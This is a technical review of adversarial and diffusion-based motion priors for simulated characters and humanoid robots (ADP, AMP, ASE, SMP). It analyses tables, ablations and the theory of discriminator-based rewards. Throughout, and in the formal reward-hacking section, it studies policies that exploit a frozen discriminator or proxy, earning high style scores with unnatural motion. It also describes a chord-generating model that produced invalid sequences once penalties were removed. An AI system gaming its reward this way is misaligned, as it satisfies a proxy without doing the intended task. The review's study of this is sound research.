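m p̈ = m g + f_L + f_R

L̇ = (p_L − p) × f_L + (p_R − p) × f_R

Here m is the robot's mass, p is its centre of mass, g is gravity, L is angular momentum, p_L and p_R are the positions of the feet, and f_L and f_R are the forces on them. In the first equation, gravity and the foot forces accelerate the body, and in the second, the foot forces change its rotation.

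The optimiser keeps the body close to the commanded velocity while limiting angular momentum and foot forces. A fixed schedule sets when each foot may push, and the horizontal force on a foot can't exceed the friction limit. The results cover walking, running, turning, sidestepping and walking backwards.

Training then uses the same targets and reward formula as AMP. Lee and colleagues compared ADP with three other policies on a simulated Unitree G1. The first had no reference data. The second used a hand-written dynamics reward based on the distance between the robot's dynamics features and the averages for groups of similar reference motions. The third used AMP, with the reference trajectories converted into full-body motion. Each test pushed the robot, instantly changing its velocity by 3 m/s in one of four directions.

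| Policy | Stayed up | Largest push survived at least 80% of the time | Recovery time | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference data | 5.5% | 49.5 N·s | 10.52 s | 2.89 m/s |
| Hand-written dynamics reward | 14.1% | 66.0 N·s | 9.73 s | 2.68 m/s |
| AMP | 73.4% | 99.0 N·s | 4.76 s | 1.30 m/s |
| ADP | 91.4% | 115.5 N·s | 2.48 s | 0.84 m/s |

ADP did best on every measure, but the size of its lead over AMP is uncertain. The tested pushes increased in steps of 16.5 N·s, so the two methods differ by a single step in the third column. AMP's figures also conflict. A push of 3 m/s corresponds to 99 N·s, which AMP supposedly survived at least 80% of the time, yet its success rate for that push is 73.4%.

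Falls also inflate the recovery times, because each fall counts as a fixed long recovery. The policy without reference data nearly always fell and averaged 10.52 seconds, so the fixed value is probably about 11 seconds. On that assumption, recovery took about 2.5 seconds with AMP and 1.7 seconds with ADP in trials without a fall. Most of the gap between the two methods in the table therefore comes from AMP falling more often.

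In this experiment, the hand-written reward performed far worse than ADP's learned discriminator even though both used the same features and data, so the features alone don't explain ADP's success. The comparison with AMP is less conclusive because AMP was trained on motion derived from a single-rigid-body model. Lee and colleagues didn't compare ADP with AMP trained on high-quality motion capture, which they leave to future work.

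Removing the contact indicators from ADP lowered its success rate from 91.4% to 30.5%. The rate was 45.3% without angular momentum and 82.0% without contact forces. AMP reached 73.4% without any contact features, and the experiment doesn't show whether adding contact indicators to AMP would help.

Input length mattered just as much. ADP succeeded in 28.1% of trials with one time step of input, 49.2% with four, 91.4% with eight and 33.6% with sixteen. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop at sixteen partly to differences in timing between the simplified reference motion and the full robot.

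### What a discriminator of dynamics can miss

Lee and colleagues did not measure foot sliding, and ADP might be worse than AMP at detecting it because ADP's features contain no foot velocity. Sliding does affect the contact forces, since a sliding foot's horizontal force is at the friction limit. But the reference trajectories may also reach that limit, and the forces on a lightly loaded foot are small whether it slides or not. If the total forces and the body's movement stay the same, a foot that slides at 0.1 m/s and one that stands still can produce almost identical inputs, both with a contact indicator of 1.

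The body's pose is even less constrained. The reference model has no knees, elbows or head, so a robot that walks in a crouch with its arms held out could match the reference forces and momentum closely. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ADP doesn't enforce natural joint movement, and they plan to investigate combining it with a kinematic prior. A discriminator with both sets of features could detect a slide, because it would receive both the movement of each foot and the load on it.

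## Training against a discriminator that no longer learns

In most of the cases so far, the discriminator kept training alongside the policy, so it could lower the score of any bad motion the policy learned. A frozen discriminator can't do this, so any motion it scores too highly keeps that score, however often the policy repeats it. Training a new policy against a frozen discriminator is therefore the most direct way to find out whether a policy can exploit its errors.

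The ASE paper, by Peng and colleagues, says that policies trained against a fixed discriminator often behave unnaturally because they exploit its idiosyncrasies. It cites the AMP paper for this observation, but the experiments and appendices in that paper don't include a frozen discriminator, and every AMP policy trained together with a new one. The AMP paper's discussion even suggests that a discriminator could in principle be reused, because it never receives the task's goal. The paper's main reservation is that the discriminator's examples of bad motion come from a policy learning one particular task, which could make the discriminator less suitable for other tasks. The observation that ASE cites may therefore come from unpublished trials.

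### Why a frozen discriminator is easier to fool

Against an ideal discriminator, a perfect imitator earns a style reward of 0.75. Now suppose that the character can hold an odd crouch that appears neither in the reference motion nor in any motion the discriminator trained on. Its score could be anything. If the score happens to be 0.9, AMP's formula gives

r = 1 − 0.25 (0.9 − 1)² = 0.9975

so the crouch pays more than the reference motion itself. Over a 20-second episode of 600 steps, the crouching character collects 598.5, compared with 450 for a perfect imitator.

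In ordinary AMP training, further discriminator updates would push the crouch's score towards −1 and its reward towards 0, but a frozen discriminator keeps giving the crouch a reward of 0.9975.

AMP's loss does little to prevent stray scores like this one. It pulls the discriminator D towards +1 or −1 only on transitions it receives, and the gradient penalty flattens D only at reference transitions. The formula for the ideal discriminator, (p − q)/(p + q), is undefined for a transition that appears in neither the reference data nor the policy's motion, because it becomes 0/0. Reinforcement learning is also good at finding rare high scores. If one in a million of the transitions the character tries had a stray high score, a policy that trains for 300 million steps would come across about 300 of them.

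By the end of training, the discriminator may also have become worse at recognising bad motion. AMP's replay buffer holds only recent motion, so the discriminator has long been training on fairly competent policies. A new policy starts from random weights and flails. The discriminator hasn't trained on that kind of motion for tens of thousands of rounds, and neural networks tend to get worse at examples they no longer train on.

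A fixed discriminator can also give rewards that are too low. In ordinary training, the discriminator and the policy both start out poor and improve together, so a clumsy first attempt can still earn some reward. A discriminator that has finished training may give every clumsy attempt the minimum reward, leaving a new policy with no differences in reward to learn from.

Freezing the discriminator also removes the incentive to perform movements in the right proportions. If it were frozen when the policy perfectly matched the reference motions, it would keep returning 0 for standing still, and the reward would stay at 0.75 no matter how much time the policy spent standing.

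### Reusing a discriminator on the task it was trained for

In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy and a discriminator together with AMP, then froze the discriminator and used it to train new policies on the same task. Reuse should be easiest in this case, because even a task-specific discriminator would still suit the task. Xue Bin Peng, who led the work on AMP, co-wrote *SMP*, so a poor implementation of AMP is unlikely to explain the results.

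One set of experiments used 100STYLE, a 20-hour collection of motion in 100 styles, such as walking with the arms spread like an aeroplane's wings. The character had to reach a target location in one of 12 of these styles, each with its own AMP discriminator. To judge the results, Mu and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise the styles. The table shows results for five of the 12 styles, from the paper's April 2026 revision. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

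| Style | Task return, AMP | Task return, frozen | Style accuracy, AMP | Style accuracy, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.981 | 0.000 |
| High knees | 0.882 | 0.872 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| Crossover | 0.866 | 0.470 | 0.994 | 0.320 |
| Neutral | 0.873 | 0.755 | 0.991 | 0.426 |
| Zombie | 0.872 | 0.823 | 0.973 | 0.649 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.874 | 0.771 | 0.962 | 0.205 |

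With a frozen discriminator, most characters still reached the target but no longer moved in the intended style. For eight of the 12 styles, the task return fell by less than 0.05 or rose.

Some runs kept the style even though the discriminator was frozen. The crossover style has an average accuracy of 0.320 and a standard deviation of 0.554. If these figures summarise three runs, as in the paper's other experiments, one run must have scored about 0.96 and the other two 0. The chicken style shows the same pattern, and for the zombie style two runs must have kept the style while one lost it completely. The policy therefore doesn't always learn to exploit the discriminator, but when it does, the style can disappear completely.

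Mu and colleagues report that the frozen discriminator's accuracy dropped during policy training, though they give no figures, and they conclude that the policy was exploiting its errors. They describe the behaviours as often unnatural despite high scores, but give the details only in a video.

A discriminator's accuracy can also fall because a policy imitates the data well, and if the imitation were perfect, no discriminator could do better than guessing. But the style classifier rarely recognised the intended style, which shows that these policies did not imitate the data. Their high scores and missing style meet the definition of discriminator exploitation. The classifier is an imperfect measure because it was trained to tell styles apart, not to recognise natural movement, but its average accuracy of 0.205 leaves little doubt that the intended style was missing.

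Ordinary AMP, whose discriminator kept learning, reached an accuracy of 0.962 on the same task. The discriminator's features must therefore contain enough information to recognise the style, and the problem comes from freezing the discriminator. This is the clearest example of exploitation among the published AMP cases covered so far, although a table of style rewards would make it clearer.

### When there is no task to distract the policy

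The style experiments gave equal weight to style and task, so some of the lost style could have resulted from optimizing for task return. Mu and colleagues also trained policies without a task reward to imitate single clips. The table gives the average position error in metres after time-warping. The last column is for SMP, the diffusion-based reward the paper proposes.

| Clip | AMP | AMP, frozen discriminator | SMP |
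|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| Run | 0.088 | 0.129 | 0.067 |
| Spin-kick | 0.049 | 0.324 | 0.059 |
| Cartwheel | 0.043 | 0.419 | 0.043 |
| Backflip | 0.058 | 0.272 | 0.069 |
| Crawl | 0.011 | 0.285 | 0.011 |
| Average | 0.046 | 0.246 | 0.046 |

Errors for walking and running rose only moderately, to about one and a half times those of ordinary AMP. The cartwheel's error was almost ten times as large as with ordinary AMP, and the crawl's was about 26 times as large. A task reward cannot explain these increases. Without knowing the style rewards, it is unclear whether these policies found motions that the frozen discriminator scored too highly or got stuck at a low reward because the discriminator gave their first attempts no guidance.

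A third set of experiments shows a different kind of failure. The reference motion was either a collection of running motions from LAFAN1 or three clips of walking, jogging and running that lasted three seconds in total. The table gives task returns.

| Task | Reference motion | Task reward only | AMP | AMP, frozen discriminator | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | LAFAN1 running | 0.901 | 0.634 | 0.243 | 0.914 |
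| Target location | LAFAN1 running | 0.615 | 0.737 | 0.101 | 0.793 |
| Dodgeball | LAFAN1 running | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.204 | 0.733 |
| Target speed | Three clips | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.158 | 0.918 |

Ordinary AMP also failed at dodgeball, so we can learn little about freezing from that task. On the other three tasks, the policies with a frozen discriminator largely failed at the task itself, whereas in the style experiments they usually succeeded.

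Overrated motion alone can't explain this. On the target-speed task, the return fell from 0.904 to 0.158. With half the weight on the task, that lowers the total reward by about 0.37 per step. Raising the style reward from 0.75 to its maximum of 1 would add only 0.125. A policy would settle on the lower task return only if running normally earned a style reward below about 0.25, or if it never learned to run.

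The frozen discriminator must therefore have given useful motion too little reward or failed to guide the policy towards it. Mu and colleagues similarly explain that new policies produce motion very different from what the discriminator trained on, so it gives incorrect rewards that can lead to behaviour unsuited to the task. They conclude that adversarial priors can't be reused effectively, even on an identical task. Their results support this for policies that start from scratch and control the joints directly.

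### Why ASE could reuse its discriminator

ASE also reuses a frozen discriminator, and Peng and colleagues report that exploitation is largely eliminated. They attribute this to the high-level policy being able to choose only among the low-level policy's skills, which restricts what the character can do.

Several features of the design make this plausible. The discriminator's examples of bad motion came from the same low-level policy that later moves the character, so the discriminator receives familiar motion when the high-level policy trains. These examples also included many falls, because a tenth of the low-level policy's episodes began with the character in a random fallen position. Since every skill variable lies on the surface of a sphere, the high-level policy can't pick an extreme value that the low-level policy never received in training.

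The restriction visibly affects the character's motion from the start of training. When Peng and colleagues chose joint targets at random, the character usually fell within a few steps, but when they chose skills at random, it performed a variety of movements and travelled in different directions. A new AMP policy therefore begins by flailing, while a new high-level policy begins with motion that the discriminator has trained on.

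Without the low-level policy, ASE's logarithmic reward would be easier to exploit than AMP's, because it has no upper limit. A transition that the discriminator mistakenly assigns a probability of 0.999 earns 6.91, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. ASE gives style a weight of 0.1, so the mistake adds about 0.62 to the total reward per step. A policy could give up two thirds of the task reward to get this and still increase its total reward. The small weight therefore offers limited protection, and the low-level policy has to provide most of it.

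The evidence for the claim is thin, however. Peng and colleagues support it with the video comparison in which characters trained with the frozen discriminator's reward moved with less jitter than characters trained without it. This shows that the reward is useful, but not how much exploitation remains. Measuring that would require comparing the discriminator's scores with an independent judgement of the motion, or training a similar policy with a discriminator that keeps learning.

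### A reward based on removing noise

Mu and colleagues wanted a style reward that could stay fixed without restricting the policy in this way. Their score-matching motion prior (SMP) replaces the discriminator with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from examples. The model trains only on reference motion, so it doesn't depend on which policies were training at the time.

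To calculate the reward, the training code takes these steps:

1. It takes the last ten frames of the character's motion and reduces them to features similar to AMP's, but without joint velocities.
2. It mixes these features, x, with random noise, ε, to produce √ᾱ x + √(1 − ᾱ) ε. The number ᾱ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller ᾱ means more noise.
3. The diffusion model receives the mixture and predicts the noise.
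4. The code squares the difference between the predicted noise and the noise it actually added.
5. It repeats this at three of the 50 noise levels (22, 15 and 8, from most noise to least) and averages the errors.

The reward is exp(−w × average error), where w is a weight, so a perfect prediction earns 1 and a poor one earns close to 0. Before averaging, the code divides the error at each level by a running average for that level so that the level with the largest errors doesn't dominate.

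The idea is that the network can separate noise from motion only if the motion resembles its training data. If the character moves in an unusual way, the network's noise prediction is wrong because it includes part of the movement. The method's name comes from statistics, where the "score" of a point is the direction in which probability density increases fastest. The predicted noise estimates this direction, up to sign and scale.

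### What different amounts of noise can detect

A toy example shows why the amount of noise matters. Suppose that the reference motion consists of a single number, which is always 0, and that the character's value is x. A network that fits this data perfectly treats everything in the mixture as noise. Its squared error is then

x² ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)

The next table applies this to a small deviation and a large one. For the large one, it gives the distance, in standard deviations of the noise, between the character's mixture and the centre of the network's training examples.

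| ᾱ | Squared error when x = 0.1 | Distance from the training examples when x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (little noise) | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 (heavy noise) | 0.001 | 1 |

With little noise, the error responds strongly to small deviations. But a large deviation puts the mixture nine standard deviations from the centre of the training examples, where the network has not been trained and its output may be arbitrary, like a discriminator's output for an unfamiliar crouch. With heavy noise, the same deviation puts the mixture only one standard deviation away, which is common in training, so the prediction is more reliable. However, heavy noise also makes small deviations harder to detect.

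Jitter is a small deviation, so it should show up at the lower noise levels. Mu and colleagues found in their experiments that the error at low levels was highly sensitive to jitter, while medium levels gave better guidance for correcting faults in the behaviour itself. They warn that very heavy noise can push a policy towards generic or averaged motion. They report no jerk or other measure of jitter, so the size of the effect is unknown.

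### What the ablations support

Earlier methods of this type usually picked one noise level at random for every reward. Mu and colleagues compared this with their fixed set of three levels. Random levels gave a slightly lower error for running (0.062 m instead of 0.067 m) but a much higher error for the backflip (0.195 m instead of 0.069 m). The backflip policies trained with random levels tended to stand still or fall backwards.

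This resembles the AMP character that shuffled instead of doing a front flip, although SMP has no discriminator. SMP's reward is never negative, and these experiments used a discount of 0.99, so survival bias may have contributed. A noisy reward would make the problem worse by obscuring whether a half-finished flip was an improvement.

The reward was noisy. Across 1,024 calculations of the error for one high-knees clip, the variance was 1.14 with random levels and about 0.00001 with the fixed set. Averaging three independent values would only divide the variance by three, so nearly all of the variation must have come from the choice of level, and fixing the levels removes it.

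Dividing each error by its running average mattered even more. Without this step, the average error over a spin-kick, a cartwheel and a backflip rose from 0.057 m to 0.176 m. The step also makes the reward less sensitive to differences between the diffusion models, which were trained separately for each run.

The choice of levels made less difference, as the following errors in metres show.

| Clip | Levels 15, 8, 1 | Levels 22, 15, 8 | Levels 43, 36, 29 |
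|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| Cartwheel | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.172 |
| Backflip | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.064 |

Mu and colleagues recommend the middle set, which has the lowest average error. But its advantage comes entirely from the cartwheel, and the noisiest set did best on the other two clips. Each test also uses a single clip, and the character never has to do anything the data doesn't show. The main argument for noise is that it keeps the reward reliable far from the data. A more demanding test would therefore vary the noise levels on a task like dodgeball, where the character has to jump and dodge after learning from a model of running.

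### What a fixed reward costs to use

SMP, with its network frozen, matched ordinary AMP's average error on single clips and average accuracy on the 12 styles. It used one diffusion model for all 12 styles, while AMP needed 12 discriminators. SMP also had the highest return on all four tasks with LAFAN1 or the three short clips. Its diffusion model can generate the starting poses for training episodes, so policy training no longer requires the reference motion.

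SMP does not save time on an individual policy, however. Training a high-knees policy to reach target locations took 11.5 hours and 600 million steps with SMP, compared with 6.2 hours with AMP. The diffusion model that covers all 100 styles is larger than a discriminator for one style, and it has to run three times for every reward. Training the diffusion model typically takes up to five hours on one graphics card, but this happens only once. The finished policies run equally fast because they need neither the diffusion model nor the discriminator.

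A diffusion model doesn't guarantee good results either. SMILING, an earlier diffusion-based imitation method with an objective similar to SMP's, had an average error of 0.092 m on the six single clips, twice SMP's.

### Whether a policy can game SMP

SMP's network stays fixed while the policy searches for high rewards, so training doesn't correct the network's errors. The running averages may rescale the reward during training, but they don't train the network on the policy's motion.

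A diffusion model should give fewer stray high rewards than a discriminator, partly because it outputs many numbers instead of one. A discriminator's single output can be too high by accident. A diffusion model has to predict the noise in every feature of all ten frames, which amounts to hundreds of numbers, and SMP requires good predictions at three noise levels. The model is unlikely to do this by chance for a motion far from the data.

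A policy can also earn a higher reward than a perfect imitator even when the network is the best possible. Suppose the reference values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ᾱ is 0.5. For a character's value x, the best possible network has an average squared error of 0.25 (1 + x²). A character that reproduces the full distribution therefore has an average error of 0.5, while one that always stays at 0 has an average error of 0.25 and earns a higher reward.

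Averaging the positions of a swinging arm gives an arm hanging still in mid-swing. At low noise levels the network can detect that the arm should be moving, but heavy noise blurs the difference between a small swing and a full one, which fits the warning about averaged motion. A discriminator that kept learning would lower the reward for the average position as soon as the policy overused it, whereas SMP, whose reward does not adapt, keeps rewarding it.

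Consistent with this logic, Mu and colleagues acknowledge that SMP policies are prone to mode collapse, especially with large datasets. They suggest giving the diffusion model more detailed information about which skill the policy should use, similar to the style labels in the 100STYLE experiments.

The SMP paper reports no case of a policy earning a high SMP reward with unnatural motion, but it doesn't publish the SMP rewards needed to check. The most suspicious result is for the skipping style, where SMP's style accuracy was 0.646 and AMP's was 0.985, while SMP's task return was slightly higher. The policy may have found a motion that SMP scores too highly, or it may have sacrificed some style reward to reach the target sooner. AMP had similarly low accuracy on another style, walking with the hands between the legs, where it scored 0.690 and SMP scored 0.978.

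Mu and colleagues report that an earlier method, which used image or video diffusion models as rewards, produced characters that followed written instructions but often moved unnaturally. Those models learned from pictures, not joint movements, so the result is stronger evidence about the general risk of a pretrained reward than about SMP.

In two applications, the team added safeguards. For a box-carrying task, they capped the style reward at the current task reward or 0.3, whichever was higher. A character that stood naturally and ignored the box could therefore get at most 0.3 for style. They added the cap because the hands' contact with the box was imperfect in the recorded motion, and strict imitation could have kept the character from lifting the box. For the Unitree G1, they penalized abrupt changes in action and contact between parts of the robot's body. Like AMP's discriminator,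 SMP's diffusion model never receives the policy's actions.

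## What a high style reward shows about motion quality

AMP's discriminator and SMP's diffusion model both provide a proxy for natural motion. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) defines a proxy as a computable quantity that people use to steer or judge learning in place of a physical target. A high style reward may mean that the character moves like the performer, or only that the policy has found motion that the proxy scores too highly.

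### How a high score and poor motion can occur together

The discriminator receives selected features of two consecutive states. Two movements therefore get the same score if they have the same features, however different they look, or if they contain the same transitions in a different order.

The discriminator has limited capacity and is trained on a limited amount of recorded motion. In AMP, it has hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units, and the largest dataset lasts 434 seconds. When a motion appears in neither the recording nor the output of recent policies, its score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

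Finally, training searches for motion with a high reward, so it favours motion that the discriminator overrates. Suppose 100 ways of moving are equally natural, and the discriminator's reward for each has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring one is then overrated by about 0.25 on average, or by about 0.32 if there are 1,000 ways of moving. A discriminator can therefore be accurate on typical motion but overrate the motion that the policy learns.

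### What a limited network cannot tell apart

An example with a deliberately weak discriminator shows why capacity matters. Suppose the discriminator receives one joint angle and can output any cubic polynomial of it. The performer's joint swings between −1 and +1 radian as a sine wave. The character's joint jumps between −0.71 and +0.71 radian, spending half its time at each.

The swinging joint and the jumping joint both have an average angle of 0, an average squared angle of 0.5 and an average cubed angle of 0, so every cubic polynomial has the same average on both. If the discriminator D is a cubic polynomial, the terms in AMP's loss that favor different outputs for the two motions cancel, and the remaining terms are smallest when D is 0 everywhere. The policy then earns 0.75, the same as a perfect imitator, although its joint only jumps between two angles. A polynomial with a fourth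 power could distinguish the motions, because the average fourth power of the angle is 0.375 for the swing and 0.25 for the jumps.

A small measured difference between two distributions may mean that the distributions are close, or that the family of discriminators is too weak to detect the gap (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved a version of this for neural networks in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. They considered a generator that produces only a fixed set of examples drawn at random from the real data. Let p be the number of parameters in the discriminator and ε a negligible difference in average score. If the set has about p/ε² examples, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor, then with high probability no discriminator of this size gives the generator and the real data average scores that differ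 by more than ε.

The proof assumes that the discriminator's scores are bounded and that small changes in its parameters cause limited changes in its output. The discriminator can then represent only a limited number of meaningfully different functions, so a large enough sample gives nearly the right average for all of them. More real data doesn't help, because the discriminator's capacity is the constraint.

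The theorem doesn't show that a policy could leave out any of the transitions in AMP's datasets undetected. AMP's discriminator has 524,288 connections between its two hidden layers alone, so with ε = 0.1, p/ε² is at least 52 million, whereas the largest dataset contains about 13,000 transitions. A network this large might even memorise them all, although the gradient penalty discourages the steep functions that memorising requires.

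The theorem also doesn't describe the usual form of mode collapse. A random sample of a motion dataset contains walking and running in roughly the right proportions, while a collapsed policy may leave out running altogether. A modest discriminator could detect this much larger difference.

### Which assumptions carry over to control

The theorem compares two distributions regardless of what produced them, so that comparison applies to policies as well as to image generators. The assumption of independent examples fits motion clips less well, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

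Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, applied Arora and colleagues' distance to GAIL. They also assume independent examples, as well as a finite number of states and actions. Their error bound contains the term

12 Δ √(ln(2/δ) / m)

where Δ is the largest possible score, m is the number of examples and 1 − δ is the confidence level. If scores lie between −1 and 1, two average scores can differ by at most 2. At 95% confidence, 13,000 independent transitions make this term 0.20. If only transitions a second apart count as independent, m is 434 and the term is 1.1, more than half of the possible range.

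Physics also restricts what a policy can do. Arora and colleagues assume that a generator can produce any single example when they ask whether it can win against every discriminator of a given size. But a character's joint can't jump between two angles as in the cubic example, because it has to pass through the angles in between. On the other hand, the theorem concerns the best discriminator of its size, and a partly trained one may miss far more.

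Arora and colleagues add that if human vision is a network of moderate capacity, samples that score well with a discriminator could in principle look realistic to people even if the generator has not learned the whole distribution. Their result gives more reason to expect motion that lacks variety than motion that looks unrealistic.

A more powerful discriminator would not necessarily fix this. An unrestricted one could give +1 to exactly the 13,000 recorded transitions and −1 to everything else. Simulated motion never matches a recording exactly, so every policy would receive no reward. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the same trade-off, in which a simple family of reward functions generalises well from limited data but may rate quite different policies as similar.

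*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) concludes, more optimistically, that several GAN methods already use discriminator families rich enough to separate distributions and small enough to generalise. It shows that a discriminator-based distance is zero only for identical distributions if weighted sums of the available discriminators can approximate every bounded continuous function, a condition that cubic polynomials fail. The paper's conclusion does not cover policies that learn from a few minutes of motion.

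### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. According to Bora's summary of their result, unhackable proxies are very restricted.

| Way of moving | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1 | 1 |
| Passable | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 |

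The proxy ranks natural, passable and bad motion correctly. Yet a policy that moves naturally 40% of the time and badly the rest of the time has a true quality and a proxy reward of 0.4. If it switches to passable motion all the time, its proxy reward rises to 0.5 but its true quality falls to 0.2. The definition therefore covers almost any imperfect style reward, but it doesn't predict whether training will produce the harmful change.

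Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy reward correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks this correlation and produces a policy worse than the base policy. This definition fits the experiments with frozen discriminators, where new policies mostly lost a style that the original policy had kept. Applying it strictly would also require measuring the correlation.

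Both definitions assume a fixed proxy, but a discriminator that keeps learning isn't fixed. Suppose the data is half walking and half running. With a fixed reward per transition, a policy that mixes the two equally earns the average of what pure walking and pure running earn. Against an ideal, up-to-date discriminator, each pure policy earns 0.556 and the mixture earns 0.75. No fixed reward can produce these figures, so Skalse and colleagues' result doesn't directly cover ordinary AMP training.

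### What continued training corrects

A discriminator that keeps learning can lower the score of an exploit as soon as the policy starts to use it. The policy can only gain reward from the exploit by using it, and that use gives the discriminator the examples it needs. The frozen-discriminator results support this argument, since ordinary AMP kept the intended style on the same task.

Theory also supports a link between high style reward and motion quality, as long as the discriminator is close to ideal. Xu and colleagues show that if training reduces a standard divergence, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, between the expert's and the policy's state-action pairs to ε, the policy's total discounted reward differs from the expert's by at most an amount proportional to √ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This holds for any bounded reward that depends on the state and action, including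 a quality score that a person might assign to each step. The guarantee weakens when the discriminator is limited, and they conclude that a richer family of discriminators is then needed to narrow the gap.

Similar evidence comes from music. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany melodies with chords. Adding a discriminator raised the diversity of its chords from 20.8 to 26.6, compared with 27.9 for the human data. Harmony, the share of melody time in which the note belonged to the chord, also rose slightly, from 0.476 to 0.497.

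In that experiment, however, the discriminator countered a different reward's tendency to favour repetitive chords. A policy might still be able to exploit the discriminator itself.

### Where continued training falls short

Continued training can't correct a fault that is absent from the discriminator's input, such as foot sliding when the input is only joint angles.

A discriminator can also fail to penalize a flaw when its input contains the information needed to detect it. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule-based penalties, their model learned to produce invalid chord sequences, although the discriminator received the whole sequence. Infrequent discriminator updates may have contributed. To keep training stable, they updated the discriminator at fixed intervals during a short warm-up, and after that only when the policy was earning a high enough reward from it. In their main experiment,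 they updated it 40 times during the first 200 policy updates and 27 times during the remaining 800.

AMP's discriminator trains more regularly, but its replay buffer makes it respond to an average of recent policies. Suppose the buffer holds 24 rounds, as AMP's probably does, and the data is half walking and half running. If a policy alternates between 12 rounds of walking and 12 rounds of running, the buffer stays evenly filled with both. The ideal discriminator for that buffer returns 0, so the policy receives a style reward of 0.75 throughout, even though each version of it performs only one of the two gaits. This is an extreme case, because a real policy would probably need far more than 12 rounds to change its gait.

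The policy may also keep moving from one exploit to another. Arora and colleagues point out that the contest between generator and discriminator can have the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, where any fixed choice can be beaten once the opponent knows it. They prove that an approximately stable outcome exists if the generator is large enough, but add that ordinary training might not find it.

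Training stops at an arbitrary point in the alternating updates of the policy and the discriminator. The discriminator never trains on motion produced after the policy's last update, so a newly discovered exploit can remain in the finished policy.

### Why style rewards do not compare across steps or runs

With an ideal discriminator, the same walking transition gets a style reward of 0.556 while the policy only walks and 0.75 once the policy spends half of its time running. A style reward therefore describes a transition relative to one version of the discriminator, which depends on what else the policy was doing.

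Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) describes the discriminator as a local cost function. Lowering this cost moves the policy towards behaviour that the current discriminator classifies as more like the expert's. The score therefore gives a direction for the next update but does not measure motion quality on a fixed scale. A rising reward curve can mean that the motion has improved or that the discriminator has become worse at telling it from the data. The curve can also stay flat while both networks steadily improve.

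Discriminators from different runs can also differ in their starting weights, features and gradient penalty strength. Suppose two policies produce the same unnatural motion. One run's discriminator gives it −1, for a reward of 0. The other run's discriminator, trained with a heavier gradient penalty, gives it −0.2, for a reward of 0.64, so the higher reward is not evidence of better motion.

A fixed prior avoids most of this, and Mu and colleagues describe SMP as a stationary reward model. But SMP divides its errors by running averages, so a fair comparison of two policies would also have to use the same averages for both.

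Some comparisons are still valid. One version of the discriminator can score two movements on the same scale, although its errors affect both scores.

### What the independent measures miss

Time-warped pose error is the most common measure for a single clip. Peng and colleagues cite earlier findings that comparing joint positions relative to the pelvis better matches people's judgements of similarity.

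Time-warping preserves the order of the poses, so this measure can detect a dance with its steps in the wrong order, an error that AMP's discriminator can miss. But time-warping hides errors in tempo. Subtracting the pelvis position removes the character's path through the room, and therefore most evidence of foot sliding.

For a collection of clips, a distribution distance compares all of the character's motion with all of the data. The Fréchet distance, which is common in research on generated images, uses only averages and spreads. For one feature, its square is

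(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of each distribution. The swinging joint and the joint that jumped between two angles have the same mean and standard deviation, so their Fréchet distance is 0. Researchers usually calculate the distance from features that another network has learned. This makes such coincidences less likely, but the result then depends on that network.

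Coverage measures how much of the reference motion the character comes close to. It doesn't penalise extra motion, so a character could perform every clip, tremble the rest of the time, and still score well. The reverse measure is the share of the character's states that lie close to some reference state. It would detect the trembling if the states include velocities. Neither measure accounts for the order of movements.

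High jerk can indicate shaking, but measuring jerk doesn't detect smooth movement of the wrong kind, and a held pose has no jerk at all. A fair test therefore counts too little jerk as a fault, as well as too much. Calculating jerk also magnifies recording errors. At 30 frames per second, position errors of 1 mm can change the result by as much as 216 m/s³, so the recording and the simulation need the same frame rate and smoothing.

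Foot slip measures only how much the feet slide, so a character that stands still gets a perfect score, as does one that walks without sliding but flails its arms.

The table follows from these definitions. It shows which measures would clearly reveal five faults, with coverage calculated from poses alone.

| Fault | Pose error | Coverage | Jerk | Foot slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding one pose | Yes | Yes | Yes, too low | No |
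| Moving at half the tempo | No | No | Yes, an eighth of normal | No |
| Leaving out half of the clips | Needs a known clip | Yes | No | No |
| A tremor of 0.01 rad | No | No | Yes | No |
| A foot that slides at 10 cm/s | No | No | No | Yes |

People who rate motion can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, and their ratings are the most direct evidence when the motion is meant to convince viewers. But they can't see vibration between video frames or judge joint torques, and their ratings depend on what they are asked. For example, a fluent walk may look natural without resembling the limping performer in the reference clip. Peng and colleagues describe some AMP motions as nearly indistinguishable from the recordings, but they support this with pose errors and a video, not ratings by people who didn't know which was which.

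### How an average hid a missed leg lift

An average can hide a serious failure even when the measure is suitable. Bora trained a simulated humanoid to lift one leg by following a reference motion, using a tracking reward rather than a style reward. Training increased the size of the lift whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 rad.

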